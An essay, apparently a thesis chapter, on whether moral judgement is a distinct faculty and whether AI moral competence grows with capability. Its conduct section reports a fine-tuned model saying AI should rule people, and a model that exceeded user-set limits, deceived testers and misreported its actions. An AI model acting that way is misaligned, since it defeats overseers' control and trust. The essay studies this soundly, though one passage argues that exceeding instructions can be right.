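In another study from the same year, *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people read short texts. Reading about immoral behaviour produced an earlier response, further back on the head, than reading a word that made no sense. They conclude that the two responses involve partly different mechanisms. This is plausible, but a theft is more upsetting than a misplaced word, which could also affect the timing.

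### Knowing and caring

If moral judgement had its own power to motivate, some people might lose that motivation while keeping their other motives. Psychopaths seem to be such people, and the philosophers' dispute over them depends partly on what psychopaths know about right and wrong.

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave Turiel's questions to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British high-security hospitals. Unlike the other offenders, the psychopaths didn't distinguish harmful acts from breaches of custom in the usual way. They also mentioned the victim's suffering less often when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair thought that most people have a mechanism that makes them stop when they see someone in distress, as a dog stops attacking when its opponent submits, and that psychopaths lack it.

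The psychopaths in Blair's study treated breaches of custom as if they were as bad as hitting, and said that both would be wrong even if the rules allowed them. Blair had expected them to treat hitting as only a breach of custom. He suggested that they wanted to seem reformed, which is likely enough for men hoping to be released. But if they were giving the answers they thought would please the staff, we can learn little from those answers about whether they could distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of custom.

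In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl changed the test so that calling everything wrong would no longer help. They told 109 prisoners that most people would consider half of the acts on a list wrong even if there were no rule against them, and asked the prisoners to pick out that half. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy scores did.

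The second study is much larger and uses a better method, so Blair's result isn't a safe basis for claiming that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong. But the new test may be too easy in another way, because someone could pass it by knowing what other people condemn, as an atheist can list the sins that a church forbids. The test therefore can't show whether psychopaths make moral judgements of their own.

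Neither study measured whether people's moral judgements motivated them. If psychopaths know that an act is wrong and do it anyway without caring, then moral judgement doesn't have a motive built into it. But if they know only what others think is wrong, it may still have one. Koenigs's patients said what somebody ought to do in a story, but nobody knows what they would do on a real footbridge.

Blair's mechanism wouldn't be a specifically moral motive even if it exists. It responds to distress, so it would make both a dentist and a mugger hesitate, and it wouldn't restrain someone who cheats on his taxes. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, argues that the brain has no special system for moral values and tracks them with a general one that also handles other rewards. If so, the caseworker who picks up the phone because the family deserves a hearing is weighing that against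 her lunch on the same scale. Zhu and colleagues didn't find activity in the usual valuation areas, but that may be because their participants had nothing to gain or lose by their choices and so had nothing to weigh.

### How much of a faculty the evidence supports

Most of this evidence suggests that moral judgement relies on general mental abilities. Inferring what others think and feel has the best support, because it is associated with moral judgement in brain scans and disrupting it changes people's verdicts. Imagining outcomes and reacting to them emotionally also seem to matter, since damage to the hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex affects moral judgement. Reliance on these abilities would explain why moral judgement involves areas across the brain, and why no known injury removes it without impairing other abilities.

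Moral judgement is still separate in a more modest sense. People apply distinctions they can't explain, such as the one between means and side effects, and children treat rules against hitting differently from rules about pyjamas before anyone could have taught them a theory. One could call this a moral faculty in the sense that a good cook has a faculty for seasoning. The cook's skill is reliable and has its own subject matter, but it consists of taste, memory and practice.

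A defender of a stronger faculty can fairly say that brain scans are biased against finding one. A scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of nerve cells at each point, so a small moral circuit inside an area used to infer what others think would look like part of that process. Better instruments might find such a circuit, but for now this argument only offers a reason why the evidence is missing.

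### What a clear answer would leave open

Even if researchers found a circuit that is active only when people make moral judgements, that wouldn't settle whether moral thinking differs radically, in Adler's sense, from other thinking. The reading region develops out of ordinary visual cortex through practice. A moral circuit might likewise develop because a child spends years judging who started a fight and whose turn it is, and it might do nothing that neighbouring circuits couldn't have learned to do. The separate region would then be the result of a difference in the amount of practice.

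Even if moral judgement shares all its circuits with other thinking, it could still do something of a different kind, just as a person uses the same muscles to doodle and to sign a confession. Korsgaard's Kantian view requires that people be moved by the thought that they ought to do something. Ruth might have that thought using the same parts of her brain that she uses to decide whether to take an umbrella, and she would be no less answerable for leaving the children hungry.

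The finding also wouldn't tell us what a machine needs. In the last chapter of the thesis, Fu argues that large language models can already engage in moral thinking, and counts this as further evidence that a special system isn't responsible for such thinking. If the models really can, then a general learner can do the job without a moral faculty. That doesn't show that people do it the same way, since a calculator and a child can get the right answer to a sum by different methods.

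## Does moral competence come with general ability in AI systems?

If people judge right and wrong mostly with abilities they also use for other things, a machine that acquired those abilities might learn to judge well too. This view suggests that more capable AI systems should generally be better moral judges and behave better. If moral sense differs in kind from intelligence, some very capable systems should judge or behave badly.

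Both predictions are less definite than they look. Darwin thought that intellect produces a conscience only in a creature with social instincts, so his view allows for a brilliant but ruthless machine. A sentimentalist can accept that capable systems usually turn out decent, as long as ability doesn't guarantee decency. The most useful evidence would come from changing a system's ability while keeping its moral training fixed, or the reverse.

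The answer also depends on whether researchers measure a system's verdicts, its reasons or its conduct. Suppose a mother forgot to report two weeks of paid work. If an official asks the welfare office's AI system whether to stop her payments, it gives a verdict, and if he asks why, it gives reasons. If the office puts the system in charge of the payments and sets it a savings target, what it does with her payments shows its conduct. Being good at one of these doesn't guarantee being good at the others, just as a corrupt official may speak well about integrity. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' moral abilities, and found that researchers had concentrated on verdicts and neglected the quality of the reasoning.

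### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012, Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, the most general form of the idea that ability and morality can vary independently. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something a system pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at predicting, planning and working out how to achieve things. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows some exceptions, because a very simple system couldn't have a goal that only a complicated mind can represent.

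One argument for the thesis uses the example of a planning program with two parts. One part predicts the outcome of each available action, and the other scores each outcome. The program takes the action whose outcome scores highest. If an engineer reverses all the scores, the program will pursue the outcomes it used to avoid, but it will predict and plan exactly as well as before. So its skill at predicting and planning doesn't determine which outcomes it pursues.

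Large language models don't have a separate list of scores that an engineer could reverse. Whatever guides their behavior is spread through the same network that stores their general knowledge. So this argument, like the sentimentalist one, shows only that ability can exist without good aims, not how often it will.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that people who warn about AI use the word "intelligence" in two senses. When they say that machines will surpass us, they mean general intelligence, the abilities that let people handle many kinds of problem, but when they say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only skill at finding means to ends. Ordinary adults can also ask whether a goal is worth having. A machine that made paperclips and couldn't ask this about its own goal wouldn't surpass us in general intelligence. If it could ask, we couldn't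 assume that it would go on making paperclips.

One reply is that a machine doesn't need to question its goals to be dangerous, because it could achieve them by planning, persuading and inventing better than we do. That seems right about the danger, but planning in a changing world involves dropping some goals and adopting others, and it would be odd if a machine could do this with every goal except one.

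Another reply is that questioning a goal needn't lead to a better one. To decide whether paperclips are worth making, the machine needs some standard, and if its only standard is the number of paperclips, it will conclude that they are. A Kantian would say that reason supplies a standard of its own, but Humeans have long disputed this. Müller and Cannon are right that Bostrom's "intelligence" leaves out something that matters, but they haven't shown that a machine that had it would come to care about people.

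### Why a right answer may be a copy

Early in 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence in language models, which they distinguish from moral performance. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. We usually infer competence from performance in people, but Haas and colleagues think this is unsafe for models, because their training data includes most of the moral problems that experts have devised, along with people's answers to them.

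*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem: a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. The paper proposes testing models on problems they can't have seen, where copying a familiar answer leads to a mistake. In one example, a man donates sperm so that his son and the son's wife can have a child. This raises real questions about a child whose grandfather is also his biological father. But a model that condemned the arrangement as incest would probably be reacting to the words "father", "son" and "sperm", since no relatives have had sex.

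Morality also depends on many details at once. The philosopher Joshua May, one of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of lying to a spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the university newsletter that interviewed him, the researchers want tests that vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that the model's answer changes only with the relevant ones. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence but says future ones might.

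In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) think the hardest problem in the roadmap is that a model can answer from many moral outlooks, including incompatible ones, so it may not have a standpoint of its own to measure. They add that if moral competence includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it.

Children also learn their first moral opinions by copying. A girl who says hitting is wrong because her father says so is only performing, in this sense, until she can apply the idea to something he never mentioned, such as spreading a cruel rumour. So the facsimile problem is a reason to test models on cases where copying and understanding would lead to different answers, which most studies so far didn't do. It isn't a reason to dismiss whatever a model learned from people.

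### Verdicts

People who read moral advice from a model often prefer it to advice from an expert. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two studies by Danica Dillion and colleagues, published in 2025. In one, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those by other people. In the other, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". They rated the two about equally nuanced.

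These ratings measure what readers think of the advice. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which accounts for some of its lead. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes a similar criticism of an earlier experiment, in which people compared ten pairs of answers by GPT-4 and by undergraduates. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, so Dillion's participants were judging the model on something very close to what it had been trained to do.

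Models do worse in experiments that check whether their answers are consistent. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports four studies by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. They gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation to 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the dilemmas, the models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. They also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. A model with this bias would answer "no" both when an official asks whether to stop the mother's payments and when he asks whether to continue them.

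Both biases appeared again when the researchers reworded the dilemmas, for which they recruited 474 more people, and when they used everyday quarrels from Reddit. The human participants didn't share the bias towards "no". In the cooperation problems, though, the models chose the unselfish option more often than people did.

The last of the four studies looked for the cause of the biases. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both, but the version that had only been through pretraining (the first stage of training, on a huge amount of text) had neither. Nor did a version that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) with data from psychology experiments. Maier concludes that the effort to make models behave as companies and users wanted probably introduced the biases. If so, the biases are weak evidence about how intelligence affects moral judgement.

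*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models can also be swayed by how a test labels its options. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model's choices fit any ranking. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than sacrilege, it should judge cruelty worse than sacrilege. If it judges sacrilege worse than cruelty instead, its choices form a cycle that no ranking can fit.

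The researchers showed five models pairs of short stories about seven kinds of wrong, including physical cruelty, unfairness and disloyalty, and asked which story in each pair was worse. They used six sets of stories at different levels of seriousness and showed each model every set in two versions, with the order within each pair reversed in one of them. This produced 60 sets of choices. The model's majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of them, but the model followed its ranking at least nine times out of ten for every pair in only 8.

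Wasson and colleagues stress how weak this result is, but 36 rankings out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Seven wrongs make 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹, or 2,097,152, possible patterns of choice, of which only 5,040 form a ranking. A model choosing at random would produce one about once in 416 attempts. A bigger problem is that reversing the order of the stories within each pair changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical cruelty as the worst wrong in one version and as the second least serious in the other. A model that picked the first story in each pair could produce a consistent ranking without any moral judgement, if the stories always came in the same sequence.

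Averaging each model's choices over all twelve sets made four of the five models appear to share nearly the same ranking, with physical cruelty at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. Most people rank those two the same way. For three of the four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings the model had produced. Someone who looked at the welfare system's record over ten thousand families might likewise conclude that it gives more weight to sick children than to late forms, even though many of the cases were decided by which of the two came first in the file.

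GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. But all five models had to answer without reasoning first, and models that reason can reach different conclusions. People also change their answers when the options are in a different order, though a caseworker who noticed herself doing this would probably be embarrassed.

### Reasons

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) scored the reasoning in AI models' answers to moral dilemmas. Philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should make, and a program checked how many of them a model's answer covered. They reported that neither a model's size nor its results on tests of mathematics, coding and science predicted its score, which counts against the view that moral competence comes with general ability.

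In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) thought the test had been unfair to the models. The philosophers had written lists, but the models had to write essays, and a good essay doesn't mention everything relevant. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists too, for 100 of the dilemmas. The table gives the percentage scores of three leading models and four much smaller ones, with both essays and lists measured against the philosophers' lists.

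| Model | Writing a list | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The leading models scored about 3 points higher on average than the small ones when writing lists and about 15 points higher when answering freely. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models can identify which considerations matter but lack the ability to organise them into a sound answer. If that is right, general ability helps a model only a little in identifying moral considerations but a good deal in using them.

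I suspect the lists were too easy. The program that marked them only checked whether a list expressed the same point as the philosopher's, and general items such as "considers everyone affected" could match a lot. One of the smallest models scored 81%, so the test may not distinguish good lists from mediocre ones. The gap in the free answers is more impressive, but the leading models were also fine-tuned much more carefully, so we can't attribute the whole gap to ability.

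The table also makes Chiu's result less surprising. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the oldest of the three leading models and wrote the weakest list, yet it gave the best free answers. Ability seems to make a clear difference when the gap is enormous, but much less of one among models that are all very capable.

The dilemmas in these tests have already been reduced to the facts that matter, but real files are messier. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on standard dilemmas, but several did worse than people when they had to pick out the important facts from irrelevant ones. Such a model might write well about fairness but miss the line on page 31 of a file that mentions the father is on dialysis.

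*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about eight models. Irrelevant material changed how many moral considerations they listed but had much less effect on what those considerations were. Newer models may be better at handling such material, or the second test may have been easier. Either way, picking out the relevant facts looks like a skill that improves with general ability, because a model also needs it to find the error in a long contract.

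### Conduct

A model can give moral advice without acting on it, so we need other evidence of how it acts. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies computer code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The examples contained no discussion of ethics. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should rule over people, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o never answered these questions that way.

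In a comparison group, the examples contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for the code to use in teaching a computer security class. That version of the model stayed well behaved, so the code itself did not cause the bad behavior. The cause seems to have been the sort of assistant the examples implied, one that knowingly lets down the person who trusts it.

Later work supports this explanation. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside the models trained on flawed code. The same pattern is strong when a model reads the words of villains and other disreputable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model behave badly, and weakening it made a misbehaving model behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage. A model learns in pretraining how characters of many kinds talk and act, and the flawed code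 apparently shifted it towards behaving like the bad ones.

A little extra training turned a decent model into a malicious one that still wrote fluently and knew most of what it had known before. This is the nearest thing to a direct demonstration that a model's conduct can change without much change in its ability. But the model differs from the planning program, where an engineer could change one score and leave the rest alone. Training it to be untrustworthy about code made it behave worse in many other ways, as though it had learned that bad habits go together. That looks more like a person's character than a list of goals, though it doesn't show that the model cares about anything.

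A commercial example followed in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, but worse at staying within the limits that users set, and that it might carry on without asking for permission. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, and that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

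If moral conduct simply improved with ability, we wouldn't expect this. However, going beyond one's instructions isn't always wrong. A caseworker who is told to close twenty files by Friday but calls one of the families anyway has exceeded her authority and done the right thing. Misreporting what one did is harder to excuse. It would be bad if the welfare system searched the mother's bank records without permission, and worse if it then reported to the office that it had only read her file.

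Greater ability may not have made GPT-6.1 Astra worse, either. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. A developer who rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks may also be rewarding it for ignoring restrictions. If so, the same training would have caused both the improvement and the decline. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

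Outside testers had already seen something similar in GPT-6 Astra, the model GPT-6.1 Astra was based on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra broke the rules of simulated tests more often than earlier OpenAI models did, sometimes after reasoning that an action was not allowed. The Institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Even so, a system that identifies a limit and then ignores it needs a stronger tendency to act on its judgement more than it needs better judgement, and Hume would have expected these to be separate problems.

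### What training hides

Because companies train nearly all these models towards approved answers, a model's good advice may come from that training rather than from its intelligence. Its faults may also come from training. Chatbot training seems to have given Llama its bias towards "no", and rewards for persistence may have made GPT-6.1 Astra careless about its limits. The companies with the most capable models also tend to spend the most on correcting them, so even a perfect correlation between ability and good behaviour wouldn't show whether ability or correction produced the behaviour.

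An experiment could separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning if researchers controlled both. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did something like this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* for reasoning errors, such as answering the same question differently when its wording changes. They fine-tuned the same models several times from different random starting points to see how much the errors varied by chance. Then they swapped the fine-tuning data between models with different pretraining. The errors depended mostly on the pretraining. This differs from what Cheung and colleagues found for moral dilemmas, so we can't assume that every bias has the same source.

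To test whether moral competence comes with general ability, researchers could pretrain four models of increasing size on the same text and make three copies of each. They would give one copy no moral training, train another to treat families fairly in benefit cases, and train the third to follow an unfair rule, such as favouring families whose surnames come early in the alphabet. All the copies would get the same training in following instructions and using tools. The researchers would then test them on matters other than benefits, such as hospital queues and school places, and score their verdicts, reasons and conduct separately.

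Let *A* be a model's general ability, and let *T* be 1 for fair training, 0 for no moral training and −1 for unfair training. A simple formula for the moral score *M* is then

*M* = *a* + *bA* + *cT* + *dAT*

Here *a* is a starting level, *b* is how much ability improves morality regardless of the training, *c* is the direct effect of the training, and *d* is how much ability strengthens that effect. One more unit of ability changes the score by *b* + *dT*. The table shows two possible results, with invented numbers.

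| Possible result | Fair training | No moral training | Unfair training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 2, *d* = 0.5 | +2.5 | +2 | +1.5 |
| *b* = 0, *d* = 2 | +2 | 0 | −2 |

In the upper row, models become more moral as they become more capable, and the more capable ones begin to stop following the alphabet rule, as we should expect if moral sense grows out of ordinary abilities. In the lower row, greater ability only makes a model better at whatever it was trained to do, as the orthogonality thesis would lead us to fear. With fair training, the two rows are almost the same. Nearly every commercial model belongs in that column, so comparing commercial models can't settle the question, however many researchers test.

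If larger models scored higher in the column for no moral training, they might only have absorbed more of the many moral opinions in the text they learn from. Researchers could repeat the experiment after removing explicit moral discussion from that text, but novels and news reports would still describe evictions from the point of view of people who mind them. The result would then reflect ability combined with human culture, although a child also has only that combination to learn from.

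There is already a hint about unfair training. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a more capable model than GPT-4o, on their flawed code, roughly half its answers were bad, compared with about 20% for GPT-4o. That fits the lower row, where ability makes the effects of bad training worse. But the comparison covers only two models, and they differ in more than ability.

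## Would a more intelligent being be more of a moral agent?

Suppose that a future version of the welfare system is a moral agent, and that it is as far ahead of the caseworker in intelligence as she is ahead of a chimpanzee. It makes no difference here whether its lead comes from speed, numbers or quality, the three categories in Bostrom's scheme. The system might seem to be more of a moral agent than she is, because it understands more of what it does. It might also seem to matter more than she does, so that its interests should come before hers. This second idea, which is more frightening, is about the system as a moral patient.

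### Adler's warning

In the lecture where he tied responsibility to an immaterial factor, Adler also asked what would follow if human beings differed from other animals only in degree. We put animals to work, eat them and exterminate them as pests, and we often defend this by saying we are superior. He argued that if superiority in degree is a good enough defence, superior people could use it to justify treating inferior people the same way.

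Adler thought it wasn't enough to reply that racists have their facts wrong, because individuals differ enormously in ability even if no race is superior to another. He imagined a future in which scientists can measure these differences accurately, and an elite of mathematicians, scientists and technologists controls all the world's armed force. When the planet becomes too crowded, the elite decides to exterminate the less able half of humanity. Adler asked what would be wrong in principle with that decision if minds differ only in degree.

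His elite were human, but the same reasoning would apply to machines. A system that exceeded us by more than we exceed cattle could defend using us, just as we defend using cattle.

The warning gives us no evidence that minds differ in more than degree, since a belief can have terrible consequences and still be true. It also assumes that our superiority justifies how we treat animals. Someone who thinks factory farming is wrong can say the elite would be wrong for much the same reason. And Adler's remedy, a radical difference in kind, wouldn't protect us from a superior being. If we may use animals because we have something they entirely lack, then a machine that has something we entirely lack may use us. To rule that out, we would need a reason to think that having enough of some ability gives a being full moral standing, and that having more of it adds nothing.

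### Points inside a circle

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) holds that we owe equal justice to every moral person, meaning any being that can have a plan for its own life and a sense of justice, which is a normally effective desire to act on just principles. People have these capacities in different amounts, but Rawls argues that the capacities can still be a basis for equality because being a moral person is a range property, an idea he explains with a circle.

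A point (*x*, *y*) is inside a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin if *x*² + *y*² is less than 1. This sum is 0 at the centre. At (0.9, 0.4) it is 0.97, so that point is very near the edge, but it is inside the circle just as much as the centre is. At (0.9, 0.5) the sum is 1.06, so that point is outside.

On this view, an unusually strong sense of justice is a talent like any other. A very impartial woman may make a good judge and enjoy the benefits of the job, but her basic rights are no greater than those of the people who appear before her. Likewise, if the welfare system were much fairer than the caseworker, that would be a reason to give it the difficult files, but not to put its interests ahead of hers.

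Rawls was explaining whom we owe justice, so his threshold is for moral patients. He thought beings below it still matter, and he called cruelty to animals wrong. The capacity he chose is also a large part of what makes someone a moral agent, so we can use the same idea for agency. Every being that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does would then be equally a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders instead use their threshold to sort agents into good and evil.

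### Why six feet?

Arneson (1999), in *What, if Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, compares thresholds of this kind to a theory that tall is better than short and that everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. If height matters so much, it is odd that it stops mattering at six feet. People also vary in how committed they are to fairness and how good they are at working out what is fair. Arneson objects that Rawls doesn't say where the threshold lies or give a plausible reason to ignore differences above it.

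The philosopher Ian Carter replied in 2011 that the complaint about where the threshold lies shows only "the inevitable vagueness of any threshold that can qualify as so fundamentally significant". Nobody can say exactly when a child becomes an adult, but there are clearly both children and adults. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* responds that a vague threshold can still be arbitrary. Suppose we could score the relevant ability from 0 to 10. A theory might treat scores between 5 and 6 as borderline, but it would still need a reason for putting the borderline range there and not between 7 and 8.

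Arneson's complaint about differences above the threshold needs a separate answer. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, calls it the variations objection. Carter answers that respecting people includes treating them as opaque. Once someone clearly has the basic abilities of an agent, we should treat her as a person who runs her own life, without looking inside to measure how good those abilities are. A city that gave its residents votes in proportion to their scores on a reasoning test would insult even those who scored well.

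This is a reason to ignore the differences, and the six-foot theory offers no such reason. But it may not help us with a much more intelligent machine. We don't treat toddlers as opaque, because we can't help seeing that they would make poor decisions on their own. A machine might see our limitations just as easily and conclude that we too need looking after.

Another way to avoid the problem is to find a property that doesn't come in degrees. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other beings in caring which of their own desires moves them to act. A smoker, for example, may want to act on her desire to quit rather than her desire to smoke. Arneson replies with an example of two kinds of deer that are alike except that one, when in heat, feels a brief revulsion against its own desire to graze. It would be absurd to call that deer a person and the other a thing.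 Frankfurt could require the revulsion to come from reflection, but a deer, a child and a philosopher might reflect to different degrees, so the problem would return.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that we can't consistently hold both that all persons are equal and that persons stand far above other animals. Adler would have agreed, at least if humans and other animals differ only in degree, and he feared that people would respond by giving up equality. The paper instead rejects human superiority over animals.

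A threshold is easier to defend for moral agency than for height, because beings above it can do something that beings below it can't, while people don't gain a new ability on reaching six feet. If you tell a dog why it shouldn't have eaten the birthday cake, it responds to your tone of voice rather than to the reason. The caseworker can understand the reason, dispute it, or admit that she was wrong. A more intelligent being might do all this better, but it would still be doing the same kind of thing.

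### Standing above persons

The philosopher Allen Buchanan relied on that practice in 2009 to defend a threshold for standing, in response to the worry that genetic engineering or brain implants might create humans who matter more than the rest of us. As Agar (2012) explains in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Buchanan thinks a being has the standing of a person if it can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and answer to them in turn, no matter how well it does so. Improving these abilities would therefore produce an enhanced person, not a being of higher rank.

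Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's response fails. Agar takes from Douglas a distinction between strong and weak thresholds, which shows one weakness in the response. No improvement above a strong threshold changes a being's standing, whereas very large improvements above a weak one might, though moderate ones don't. Agar compares weak thresholds to the classes at a language school, where students in the intermediate class vary a good deal but there is still an advanced class above them. Human equality is compatible with either kind of threshold, because everyone we have ever compared falls within the human range, so it can't show that there is no higher moral status.

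The philosopher Jeff McMahan has suggested that a being with higher moral standing than ours might have more protection against being sacrificed for others. Most people think it wrong to kill one innocent person to save two, but many would accept sacrificing a few power-station workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. If they are right, our protection has limits, but it could be wrong to sacrifice the higher being even to save the town.

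Buchanan's best challenge is to ask what the higher ability would be. Every suggestion, such as doing enormous sums in one's head, seems to describe only a cleverer person. Agar replies that we should expect this, because if the higher standing depends on a way of thinking, anyone who really understood that way of thinking could do some of it and would already have the standing. He recommends deferring to sincere beings much more intelligent than we are, as he does in mathematics, where he accepts that 0.999… equals 1 even though it still seems absurd to him.

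But a mathematician can show a doubter the proof, and gains nothing if the doubter accepts it. A system that claimed higher standing for itself would gain a great deal if we believed it, and on Agar's account we couldn't fully follow its argument. Even a sincere claim could be wrong, since plenty of aristocrats have sincerely believed they mattered more than their servants. Agar and Douglas give us good reason not to rule out higher standing, but no reason to grant it to any particular machine. Agar thinks creating such beings would be wrong, because their needs would take precedence over ours and we have no duty to create them.

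Even if a machine had higher moral status, that wouldn't make it more of a moral agent. Agar distinguishes raising a being's status from improving its moral dispositions, such as by making it more empathetic. A paramedic doesn't treat the more conscientious of two casualties first, because being more conscientious doesn't give someone higher status.

### Equally agents, unequally responsible

If moral agency has a threshold, abilities above it may still affect how responsible an agent is for a particular act. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) gives the two usual conditions for responsibility, control over one's actions and awareness of their moral implications. Intelligence helps with awareness. A system that can foresee an eviction has less excuse for causing one than a clerk who could not have foreseen it. The effect of intelligence on control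 is less clear, since a highly intelligent person can foresee how his next drink will harm his family and still be unable to refuse it.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza combined the two conditions in 1998 in an account of reasons-responsiveness. Roughly, a person is responsible for an act if it comes from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons. Using that process, she must recognise reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern, but she needs to act on a good reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation, not in all of them.

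This test is easy to pass. The philosopher Alfred Mele gives the example of a man who is so afraid of leaving his house that he would miss his daughter's wedding, though he would run outside if the house caught fire. He seems to pass, yet it would be harsh to blame him as much as a father who misses the wedding to watch football.

In 2013, Justin Coates and Philip Swenson proposed that responsibility comes in degrees because reasons-responsiveness does. The frightened father would respond only if his situation were drastically different, while the football fan might have gone if his wife had asked him twice, so the fan is more to blame. Dana Nelkin reached a similar conclusion in 2016, arguing that the harder it is for someone to do the right thing, the less blame she deserves for failing and the more praise for succeeding. A machine that could save a family's home without effort would then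 deserve little credit for doing it and a lot of blame for not doing it.

On these accounts, the differences that Rawls's threshold ignores can still affect how much an agent has to answer for, but not whether it is an agent or how much its interests count. People seem to make a similar distinction about machines. Arvan cites research by Kneer and Stuart (2021) in which people were willing to call the actions of unsophisticated AI systems wrong but tended to blame only systems that could understand what others were thinking.

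### Sixty and ninety-five

Suppose Tom and Mina, who work at a welfare office, review the same 100 files. Each file contains a letter that changes what would be fair, such as one showing that the claimant was in hospital when she missed a deadline. Tom notices the letter in 60 files and Mina notices it in 95. Both can understand why the letter matters, explain their decisions and admit mistakes, so both are moral agents. Then each overlooks a hospital letter and stops an honest claimant's payments.

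If the officials were trying equally hard, Coates and Swenson's approach suggests that Mina is more to blame, because she had more of the ability that should have prevented the mistake. Let *p* be the chance that an official notices the letter, and suppose that the blame for each oversight is also *p*. The expected total blame over 100 files is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Letters noticed | Oversights in 100 files | Blame for each | Total blame |
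|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 80 | 0.20 | 16 |
| 60% (Tom) | 40 | 0.60 | 24 |
| 95% (Mina) | 5 | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| 100% | 0 | none to blame | 0 |

Mina is more to blame for each oversight, but Tom accumulates about five times as much blame overall. The formula is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on its details. Total blame is zero for someone who could never notice the letter, because they have a complete excuse, and for someone who always notices it, because they never overlook it, so it must be highest somewhere in between. An AI system would therefore accumulate more blame if it improved from hopeless to mediocre, and less if it improved from good to excellent.

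Most managers would still be angrier with Tom, even about a single file. Mina's mistake is out of character, while his looks like another sign that he doesn't care. If blame is a response to indifference, as many philosophers think, the managers may be right.

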